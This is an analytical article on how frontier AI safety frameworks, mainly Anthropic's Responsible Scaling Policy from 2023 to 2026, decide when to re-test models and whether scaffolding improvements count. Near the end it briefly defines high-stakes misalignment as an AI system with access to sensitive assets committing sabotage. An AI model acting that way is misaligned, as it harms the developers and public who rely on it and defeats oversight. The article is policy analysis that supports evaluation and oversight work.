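# When frontier AI safety frameworks require a new capability assessment, and whether better scaffolding counts

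## How safety frameworks decide when to test a model again

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for protecting against any the tests find. The main risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or carry out AI research on their own. Most frameworks also state, with varying precision, when the developer must repeat the tests. The timing matters because a model can become more capable after testing without further training, and better software around it is often enough to cause this. Frameworks differ on whether such an improvement obliges the developer to test again.

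Safety frameworks go back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In this post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers halt scaling if concrete evaluations showed dangerous capabilities and continue if they did not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies.

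Most frameworks consist of "if-then commitments", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make and use a biological weapon. If a model reaches that level, the developer must guard it better against theft, restrict what users can get from it, or withhold it.

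*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three common ways to test whether a model has reached a threshold. The least demanding compares the model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. A more demanding method tests for a particular skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as competence in a wet laboratory. The most demanding simulates a large part of an attack: novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without the model, and the testers compare how often they succeed. Automated benchmarks run quickly, but trials with human participants and probing by experts take much longer. Repeating every test after each software change would be impractical, so a framework needs a re-evaluation trigger, a condition that calls for a new assessment when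 it is met.

### Why a result goes out of date while the weights stay the same

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug in a program. In the simplest setup, the model receives the code as text, writes one answer and stops. It cannot run the program to test its answer and correct any mistakes.

The same model can also be run in a loop. A small control program sends it the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command. The control program runs the command in a terminal and adds the output to the model's next input, so that input includes any error message when the model writes its next command. A notes file records what the model has already tried, so early findings remain available after the full record has grown too long to fit in the input. If the repaired program still fails its checks, the loop starts another attempt. After twenty rounds the fault may well be gone, but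 the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, have not changed.

The control program, prompts, tools and memory together form a scaffold, also called a harness. A test score measures the model and scaffold together. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy on a set of general-assistant tasks by as much as 28 percentage points. A developer that tests the model giving a single answer and later sells it running in a loop has therefore tested something weaker than its product.

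A new scaffold is a type of post-training enhancement, which is any improvement made after pretraining, the long first phase of training that uses most of the computing power. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these enhancements into tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that changes the model's weights, which prompts and scaffolds do not.

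Testers try to anticipate such gains through elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. They may fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests, train it on the relevant tasks, rewrite its prompts, give it tools, or let it compute for longer. METR points out that an evaluation can badly underestimate a model without a dedicated effort of this kind. More effort can make up for careless elicitation, but even careful testers cannot use techniques that have not been invented yet, so their results become less reliable over time.

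The problem has grown as the sources of progress have shifted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training techniques and extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger training runs. The developer does not control all of this work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of fine-tuning for a typical enhancement is under 1% of the original training cost, so many people who could never train a frontier model can afford it.

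### Effective compute, and what it leaves out

Some triggers rely on a number. The simplest is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, but better algorithms can get more performance from the same compute. Effective compute accounts for these gains as well. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K would bring.

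K is the ratio C′/C₀, where C₀ is the compute used to train the baseline model and C′ is the compute the baseline recipe would need to match the new model's score. For example, if the baseline took 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 60% on a science test, and the scaling trend predicts 70% for the same recipe at 4 × 10²⁶, then a new model that scores 70% has K = 4. This is true even if better algorithms let its developer train it with only 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

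Anthropic planned to track this figure during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, which measures the model without scaffolding. If engineers later give the model better scaffolding, its training compute and its score on those datasets don't change, so K stays at 1 however much the scaffolding adds. In another footnote, Anthropic said that finding an overall metric that accounts for prompting and scaffolding was still a subject of research.

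Converting a scaffold's benefit into compute afterwards is difficult. Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of one enhancement. This works tolerably for a better prompt but often fails for agents, because a model without scaffolding cannot run code or browse the web, whatever its size. On a task that requires those things, no amount of extra training would raise the model to the agent's score, so the ratio has no meaningful value. They thought comparing two agent designs was more promising, but in 2023 they found little data for it.

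Regulatory compute thresholds can also, by design, miss improvements made after pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting the large pretraining run, which fits the known scaling laws, and leaving out later enhancements, even though these can raise capabilities significantly. That may be a sensible way to choose which models to assess in the first place, but it doesn't help decide when to assess a model again.

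### Four kinds of trigger

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address the timing or frequency of evaluations. Their triggers are of four kinds, which a framework can combine: a compute multiple, a period of calendar time, an event, and a judged gain in capability. All four are likely to fire at about the same time when a developer trains and releases a much larger model, but when only the scaffold improves, some can fire without the others.

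A developer might test a model in January and find it below the threshold for cyberattacks. In April its engineers might write a new control loop that lets the same model complete twice as many hacking exercises.

A compute multiple requires a new test once a model's training compute, or its effective compute as measured in pretraining, exceeds that of the last tested model by a set factor. The April loop adds nothing to either figure. Davidson and colleagues estimated costs for two scaffolding methods that needed no further training, though they made the model roughly 80 and 100 times as expensive to run. This trigger is attractive because the developer sets the factor in advance and can check it during training, and there is little room for argument about whether a model has exceeded it.

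Retesting at fixed intervals is cruder but in one respect safer, because the new assessment can cover everything that has changed since the last one. If the interval is six months, a developer that tested in January tests again in July, and can include the loop added in April along with any methods that outsiders have published. The testers do have to use the loop and the new methods, since repeating January's procedure would show very little. By July, the model has also run for three months with abilities that nobody has assessed. The choice of interval depends on a guess about how much can change within it.

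Under an event trigger, a developer must test again when it takes certain actions, such as releasing a new model, launching an agent, letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights. If the framework lists only new models, the April loop is an ordinary software update and requires no new test. If it also lists significant new features or changes in how people can use an existing model, the loop may count when the developer launches it. But a customer or hobbyist can write a loop too, and then the developer has done nothing to set off the trigger.

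That leaves judged gain, under which the developer tests again when it concludes that a model has become materially more capable. This comes closest to tracking what matters, and a doubled score on hacking exercises looks like a clear case. But it is somewhat circular, because the developer has to measure capability to learn whether it has risen enough to require a new assessment. The developer can mostly avoid this problem by running benchmark comparisons, the Frontier Model Forum's lightest kind of assessment, fairly often and starting fuller testing when scores jump. However, if the benchmarks still run on January's scaffold, the scores will stay close to January's. The person who decides how large a gain is material also usually works for the company that wants to ship the product.

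### Three ways to handle gains that come later

A framework can deal with later scaffolding gains by having the developer test the model again when they arrive, test at the outset with the best scaffold available, or leave a safety margin. Frameworks are judged here by which of these approaches they use, because a developer may have allowed for a new scaffold in the original test even if none of its triggers for retesting cover it.

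Testing a model again lets testers examine the real improvement instead of forecasting it. Retesting is only as good as the trigger for it, and it helps only if the developer can still act on the results. A company that serves a model through its own website or API can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but published weights cannot be recalled, so little can be done about a worrying second result after their release. For models that stay under the developer's control, Davidson and colleagues suggested monitoring how customers build on them and blocking risky enhancements as they appear, which might reduce the need for the other two precautions.

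The same researchers recommended that evaluators use the best enhancements available when they test for dangerous capabilities. In the example, a January test with a strong loop, good tools and many retries might already have revealed most of the capability the engineers obtained in April. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include some intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The best scaffold is hard to identify, because Starace found that the ranking of three designs changed with the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Testers therefore have to search again for each model, and if the search isn't thorough, existing methods may still produce gains later. Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on what the model could do with methods that don't exist yet.

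A safety margin, or buffer, is the distance a developer keeps between measured capability and a threshold to allow for later gains and for error in the test. In practice, Davidson and colleagues suggested, a developer could lower the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of passed tasks at which protective measures begin. The reasoning fits in one line. Let s be the measured capability, θ the threshold, e the allowance for test error, and g(T) the most that better scaffolds and other enhancements could add before the next test, a time T away. The model stays below the threshold as long as

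s + g(T) + e < θ.

Developers can't simply fill in these values, because most real thresholds are verbal descriptions, but the inequality shows how the three approaches trade off. Testing more often shortens T, which allows a smaller margin. If the original test used a weak scaffold, the margin must be larger, because g(T) must then include gains that testers could have found at the time. Once a model's weights are published, later tests may not help, and T has no end point.

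g(T) is the hard part to estimate because a developer has to do it before the scaffolds exist. Davidson and colleagues could not say whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling. They suspected only that each new enhancement adds less when developers stack several on the same task.

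## Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025: compute multiples and elapsed months

Anthropic's first policy used two of the four kinds of trigger, a compute multiple and elapsed calendar time, and added a safety margin. Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), in force from September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It placed Anthropic's models of the time, such as Claude 2, at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add significantly to the risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. Each level had its own security and deployment measures, and Anthropic promised to pause training before a model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

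### The 2023 policy

To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice ASL-3 abilities before a model fully had them. It committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold jump in effective compute, including during training, and every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a company post from May 2024, reports that in practice Anthropic tested a frontier model before release once it had reached four times the compute of the last tested model, and retested its most capable model every three months.

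Testing every three months covers changes that the compute trigger misses, such as a new control loop around the model. In 2023 Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from measures such as a model's error in predicting a test set of text, and the loop doesn't change that error.

Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 also took scaffolding into account. A model belonged at that level if it had the dangerous abilities immediately, or if it would have them after post-training work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Post-training work meant the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering as well as fine-tuning. A test therefore had to allow for the best scaffolding known when it was run, but scaffolding invented afterward fell outside the definition until the next test.

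Anthropic was concerned that someone who stole a model's weights could try any elicitation technique, and it acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. It therefore wanted its testers to use techniques close to its best elicitation methods.

Under the policy, if Anthropic learned that a test had been too weak and a model already on sale could pass the ASL-3 tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the safety buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

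### What the 6x buffer covered

Anthropic designed its tests to come out positive at a somewhat lower capability than the one it was worried about, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer between the two. The policy doesn't give a unit for this "6x", but it must be effective compute, because Anthropic compared the figure directly with the 4x testing interval and later called it a "scaling buffer". Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during evaluations.

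Suppose a model would reach ASL-3 at an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁶ operations. With a sixfold buffer, the tests turn positive at 10²⁶. In the worst case, a model comes in just under that mark and passes. It can then grow fourfold before the compute trigger calls for another test, which takes it to almost 4 × 10²⁶. What remains is

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover everything else, including training that continues while the testers work, any mistake in placing the pass mark, and any gains from better tools and scaffolds that effective compute doesn't capture. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the 4x interval uses up about 77% of the buffer.

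Whether 1.5 was enough depends on how fast such gains arrive. Anthropic did not publish an estimate with the 2023 policy, but it gave one a year later, in a footnote to version 2.0 about what would count as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It assumed that since about 2018 the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.2x a year and that better algorithms had contributed a further 2.8x. It informally estimated that post-training enhancements added another 3x a year.

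At a steady 3x a year, post-training gains come to 3^(1/4), or about 1.32x, in three months. A model that also used its full 4x of growth in that time would have gained 4 × 1.32 ≈ 5.3x, which is within the 6x buffer. Over six months, the post-training gain is 3^(1/2), or about 1.73x, and the total of 6.9x exceeds the buffer. On these figures, post-training gains take a little over four months to use up the spare factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4), so the three-month interval was reasonably consistent with the 6x buffer.

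There would usually have been more room than this. At the average rates in the footnote, which combine to about 35x a year, a developer's best model gains about 2.4x in three months from all sources together. But the average is a poor guide to any one scaffold, which may bring several months' worth of improvement on the day an engineer finishes it. The gains also differ between tasks, and Davidson and colleagues found that converting them into compute may not work at all for agents.

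Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, but its tests did not need to be more cautious than that. If a test was positive, Anthropic would analyse how close the model was to ASL-3, and would pause training unless stronger security was already in place. If it concluded that the test had been overly conservative, meaning that the real gap was larger than 6x, it could design new evaluations, update the policy and resume training. Anthropic added that higher safety levels might justify testing at every doubling of effective compute, or a more conservative buffer to account for how quickly post-training and elicitation techniques were improving. With a 2x interval and the same buffer, the spare factor would double to 3.

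### "Notably more capable": the rules from October 2024

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024, and split testing into two stages. Anthropic would "routinely" carry out a preliminary assessment, on new and existing models, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Only a notably more capable model needed the full set of tests. A model qualified if it met at least one of two conditions:

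- It performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other capability elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary.

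A footnote defines the elicitation methods in the second condition broadly, to include "improved prompting and agent scaffolding". Better scaffolding therefore counts, even when the weights have not changed, because the assessment covers existing models. However, Anthropic measured the accumulation of these improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric to estimate their impact more precisely. The rule therefore required a comprehensive assessment after six months, whether elicitation methods had stagnated or improved rapidly.

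If a developer tests a model in January and builds a much better control loop in April, the next three-month test under the 2023 rule would also be in April and could include the loop almost at once. Under the 2024 rule, the next test would not be due until July. Anthropic also wrote that the testing and the resulting decision should ideally be complete within about a month of the trigger, so the decision might not come until August. If the developer had built the loop in February, customers could have been using it for half a year by then.

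The officer had discretion to order an assessment without waiting. If the loop doubled the model's success rate on hacking exercises, the officer could order one the same week. This amounts to a judged-gain trigger, but a weak one, because Anthropic did not set a size of gain at which the officer had to act. It also did not require anyone to measure what each new scaffold added, so the officer might not learn of a gain.

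Version 2.0 had capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for cyberattacks, so a new scaffold could make a model far better at hacking without the model crossing a formal threshold. Anthropic listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed further investigation and promised to test for them either before or after release.

### What a comprehensive assessment had to show

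Once a trigger applied, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. In this respect version 2.0 was arguably stricter than version 1.0, which required stronger measures only if a particular test came back positive.

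The assessment had four parts. The first two required Anthropic to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed. The other two, elicitation and forecasting, dealt with scaffolds.

For elicitation, researchers had to show that, with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that an attacker might bypass the safety training or steal the weights, so they tested versions of the model without safety mechanisms that could hide its abilities. They were also expected to consider possible gains from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At minimum, Anthropic would do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. That minimum did not include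 building a strong scaffold, so the scaffold's quality depended on what testers thought a realistic attacker would build.

Anthropic also had to forecast the likelihood that further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next expected round of testing. In the safety-margin inequality, this improvement is g(T), the gain that better scaffolds and other enhancements could bring before the next test. Anthropic asked only for informal estimates of how far widely available techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks next time. It described both as open research questions and hoped the forecasts would eventually be reliable enough to support judgments about risk.

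Another footnote says the headroom was meant to cover "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The headroom allowed for the possibility that someone would modify the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it, in the months after testing. A confidential scaffold that Anthropic's engineers built for internal use would not be widely accessible, so the six-month limit was the main protection in the timing rules against that kind of improvement. Anthropic conceded that the state of research made future effects of this sort very difficult to estimate.

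The findings went into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough, and if they chose to deploy, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy. When a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. The policy had no similar option for scaffolds, such as an earlier retest or a limit on new agent features.

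These rules lasted until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2, from May 2025, changed which company insiders the security standard had to guard against. The two conditions for "notably more capable" and the footnote on scaffolding have the same wording in version 2.2 as in version 2.0.

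### Why Anthropic doubled the interval and dropped the buffer

In the changelog to version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The concern is reasonable, because a hurried test with a poor scaffold can underestimate a model's capabilities by more than they will improve in the next quarter. In that case, testing more carefully every six months gives a better picture, provided the tests improve enough to make up for three more months in which new scaffolds go untested.

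Anthropic said it dropped the 6x buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right size confidently. It also dropped the 1% allowance for elicitation, saying that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It replaced both with general requirements that testers match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

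It is hard to fault Anthropic for dropping a number that nobody could measure, but the change had a considerable effect on scaffolding. The new rules doubled the time in which untested gains could build up and removed the only stated figure for the margin meant to absorb them. Anthropic informally estimated post-training gains at 3x a year, or about 1.7x in six months, which would have exceeded the 1.5x margin that the old rules left in the worst case. Without a stated margin, outsiders could no longer make this comparison and had to rely on Anthropic's judgment that a model was "sufficiently" far below a threshold.

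### The 2024 compliance review

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of updates to the policy. In the October 2024 entry, the company reviewed its compliance with version 1.0. It found four instances of not meeting the full letter of the requirements and judged that all posed minimal risk.

Anthropic had completed its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had let teams refine their elicitation and had produced better evaluations, and it cited this as a reason for moving to six months. A three-day overrun is trivial for safety, but it is also weak evidence for the new interval, because it supports a grace period of a week or two better than another three months.

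The missing elicitation techniques are more serious. Some of the evaluations lacked basic methods such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best one, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both methods existed before 2024 and require no training and little engineering. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to test with something close to its best techniques so that the results would remain valid if a capable thief stole the model, and such a thief would certainly have tried both methods. Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

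Anthropic also admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the 6x buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. The worst-case calculation that leaves 1.5x therefore starts from a figure that was not measured in that domain. The company considered this acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth improvement with scale is a fair argument about larger training runs, but it offers less reassurance about tools and scaffolds, which can improve a model suddenly at constant scale.

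In the fourth instance, Anthropic had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with ones it thought were stronger, although one could read the policy as requiring a formal update first.

### The dispute over "routinely" and under-elicitation

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares the safety commitments of AI companies, criticized the new timing rule soon after its release. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he called it weaker than the original and singled out the word "routinely". Anthropic had promised to carry out preliminary assessments routinely, and these include checking whether six months have passed, but the policy did not specify how often that check takes place. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should simply have committed to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

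An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already required this, and that the complaint contradicted itself. Another reader suggested that the change was meant to specify when testing begins. The old rule seemed to require completed evaluations within three months of the last ones, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. Stein-Perlman then agreed that Anthropic surely intended an interval of no more than six months, but still objected that the loose wording made it hard to state exactly what the company had committed to.

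Stein-Perlman was right about the policy's wording, because "routinely" sets no deadline and finishing within a month is only what should "ideally" happen. This gap may have mattered little in practice, since it is easy to notice that six months have passed. It matters more to outsiders trying to determine whether Anthropic has broken a commitment.

Stein-Perlman also did not believe the statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, because Anthropic had just admitted to leaving out basic techniques. The employee conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but wrote that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. Stein-Perlman agreed with that narrower claim.

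So both sides thought the models of 2024 were safe because they were far from the thresholds, and neither defended the quality of the tests. The argument from distance weakens as models improve. Stein-Perlman accepted six months for the time being but expected to become uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He thought a developer should then test the final model before deployment rather than rely on a result up to six months old. He acknowledged that testing before deployment delays the release and gives the company a reason to rush the tests.

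### Releases between major models

Anthropic applied the triggers to several models it considered improvements on an earlier one. These models all had new weights, so their releases are only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would have treated a new scaffold for an old model. The releases do show how much a model could improve without setting off a trigger, and which tests Anthropic ran when none were required.

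The earliest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 under the 2023 policy. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best, but did not reach the 4x effective-compute threshold for the full evaluation protocol. On an internal test of agentic coding, in which a model works in a loop to fix bugs or add features in real software projects, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. This shows that a model could become much more useful as an agent while staying below the threshold. It does not by itself prove that the compute measure was wrong, because coding scores have no fixed relationship to compute.

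Anthropic tested the model anyway, saying that regular testing before releasing a frontier model was important even when the policy did not formally require it, partly because the company still had a lot to learn about how often to test. Its teams ran automated tests of the model's knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured how much the model helped non-experts with related tasks. They also gave it hacking challenges and software engineering problems. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a near-final version, and METR did an initial study of the model's autonomous abilities.

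For each area, Anthropic had set a score that would signal the model might be nearing ASL-3. If the model had exceeded one, a council including the Responsible Scaling Officer and outside experts would have decided whether to order more intensive tests or stronger protections. The model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus in risk-relevant areas but stayed below the set scores, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. When discussing the trigger, the company mentioned only the compute threshold and did not explain how the release related to the three-month schedule.

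In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. This is close to the kind of change an event trigger would cover, because a new way of acting on the world can make old tests less relevant. Anthropic's policy had no trigger for new features. According to the *Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic still examined whether computer use changed the risks the policy covered, and concluded that its existing threat models and evaluations were adequate at that level of ability.

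Anthropic argued that computer use alone was unlikely to increase weapons risks much in a model that lacked the relevant knowledge and skills. For cyberattacks, it said computer use added little to what existing tools could already do. The feature might let novices run scripts through a graphical interface, but Anthropic thought that people who needed such help would lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. For autonomy, the company was testing software engineering, and clicking through windows did not seem essential to that. These arguments were plausible for a feature that still failed most of the time, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the question as the ability improved.

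The same addendum contains a small scaffolding experiment. On OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a real computer, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time when it could take 15 steps. Anthropic then tuned the prompt and allowed 50 steps, and the success rate rose to 22%, compared with about 72% for humans. That is nearly 50% more successes from the same weights, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On a separate software benchmark the model scored 49%, and Anthropic wrote that it expected dedicated scaffolding and prompting to improve the result further, so it knew at release that people could get more out of the model than its published scores showed.

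This release did not trigger the full protocol either. Anthropic again tested for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks, this time with stronger elicitation, and had the American and British AI safety institutes and METR test the model too. The score on the internal coding test had risen from 38% for Claude 3 Opus to 78% over two releases, neither of which triggered the full protocol.

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, got much lighter treatment. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had applied as a precaution to Claude Opus 4 three months earlier. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model met neither of the two conditions for "notably more capable", and that the policy therefore did not require new evaluations. The addendum gives no figure for the gain in effective compute, so readers cannot tell how far below 4x the model was. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Opus 4.1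 Is An Incremental Improvement* draws the natural conclusion that all testing under the policy had been optional for this release.

Anthropic chose to run automated tests only. It held no trials with human participants and no sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous abilities, and it did not ask its government partners for new tests before release. It also left out one of its two internal test suites for AI research, a survey of how its own staff used the model, and tests on which earlier models had already scored close to the maximum. The remaining results support its description of the model as an incremental improvement:

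| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology questions (score) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task (score) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speedup in optimizing low-level code | 72.65x | 58.47x |
| Average best speedup in optimizing model training | 2.993x | 2.837x |

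Several scores fell, and Anthropic attributed the declines to normal fluctuation. In software engineering, the new model was fewer than three problems short of the company's mark for concern, which was 50%, or 21 of the 42 problems. A better scaffold might have closed that gap. But the 50% mark was a checkpoint on the way to the AI research thresholds, and the model already had ASL-3 protections, so passing the mark would not in itself have meant that the safeguards were inadequate.

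Opus 4.1 came out about three months after Opus 4, so the 2023 rule would have required a new evaluation around the time of its release, however small the improvement. Under the 2024 rule's longer interval, Anthropic could wait until about November.

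## Anthropic's 2026 rules: scheduled risk reports and updates for stronger models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, dropped the company's two conditions for a new comprehensive assessment, which were a fourfold gain in effective compute and six months of accumulated elicitation. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it judges that a new model goes significantly beyond those it has already discussed.

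A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public, including old ones. It also covers models that only the company's staff use, if Anthropic determines that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Internal models that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" are always in scope.

The reporting schedule therefore remains the main trigger for a model that improves without retraining, but Anthropic's duties when a report is due are less specific than before. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to document capability evaluations for each model in scope. Unlike the 2024 rules, it sets no standard for elicitation, requires no forecast of later gains, and does not mention scaffolding. Anthropic may also discuss similar models as a group, and the evaluations it documents don't have to be new.

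Anthropic's original commitment to pause after a bad result, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, is also no longer unconditional. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

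### Why Anthropic gave up the old conditions

In the post introducing the rewrite, Anthropic said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests no longer supported a claim that the risk was low, but they didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A precise rule for when to test a model is of limited use if the test can't show whether the risk is high or low.

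Anthropic had run into the same problem with AI research. On February 10, 2026, it wrote on its updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The new rules extend this practice of publishing an analysis once Anthropic judges that a model is stronger.

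This is a reasonable case for writing fuller analyses and relying less on individual test scores, but it doesn't explain why the new rules leave out scaffolds. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, that they can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and that new risks emerged with each of these abilities. All of these abilities depend on software around the model as well as on training, so a trigger for major new tools would have been a logical addition.

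### The two triggers between reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, provides for "off-cycle updates", which are analyses of a single model outside the regular reports. Anthropic owes one in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research.
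- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks of this kind it has analyzed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

High-stakes misalignment refers to an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets, for instance inside an AI company, and could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Neither trigger has a numerical threshold, and the policy does not define "significantly". The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, but the policy sets no deadline for making one.

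The triggers were somewhat different in February:

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date that a Risk Report describes | Day of publication | Coverage date, up to 30 days earlier |
| Comparison for a newly released model | Models in the latest Risk Report | All models whose risks Anthropic has analyzed in public |
| What starts the 30-day deadline | A finding that an internal model is in scope for Risk Reports | A finding that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those already analyzed |
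| Internal risks that count | All the policy's threshold risks, including weapons | High-stakes misalignment and automated research |

Most of this rewording probably dates from version 3.3, of May 26, because that version's changelog mentions a refined approach to off-cycle updates and the 3.4 changelog does not. Version 3.3 also revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

With the new comparison for public releases, Anthropic doesn't have to keep writing updates about models of similar strength, because a system card that analyzes one model's risks raises the baseline for judging the next. Several small steps could add up to a large gain without any of them requiring an update. But the baseline rises only when Anthropic publishes an analysis, so it would have to discuss the models along the way.

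The change to the internal trigger matters more for scaffolds. Under the February text, large-scale autonomous research was enough to bring an internal model into scope and start the 30-day deadline. The July text mentions such research only in the rules on what a Risk Report covers. The next report must still cover a model that does this work, but the deadline now depends on a comparison of risks. Anthropic might still apply the research clause to both coverage and the deadline, since the two passages describe the risks in nearly the same words.

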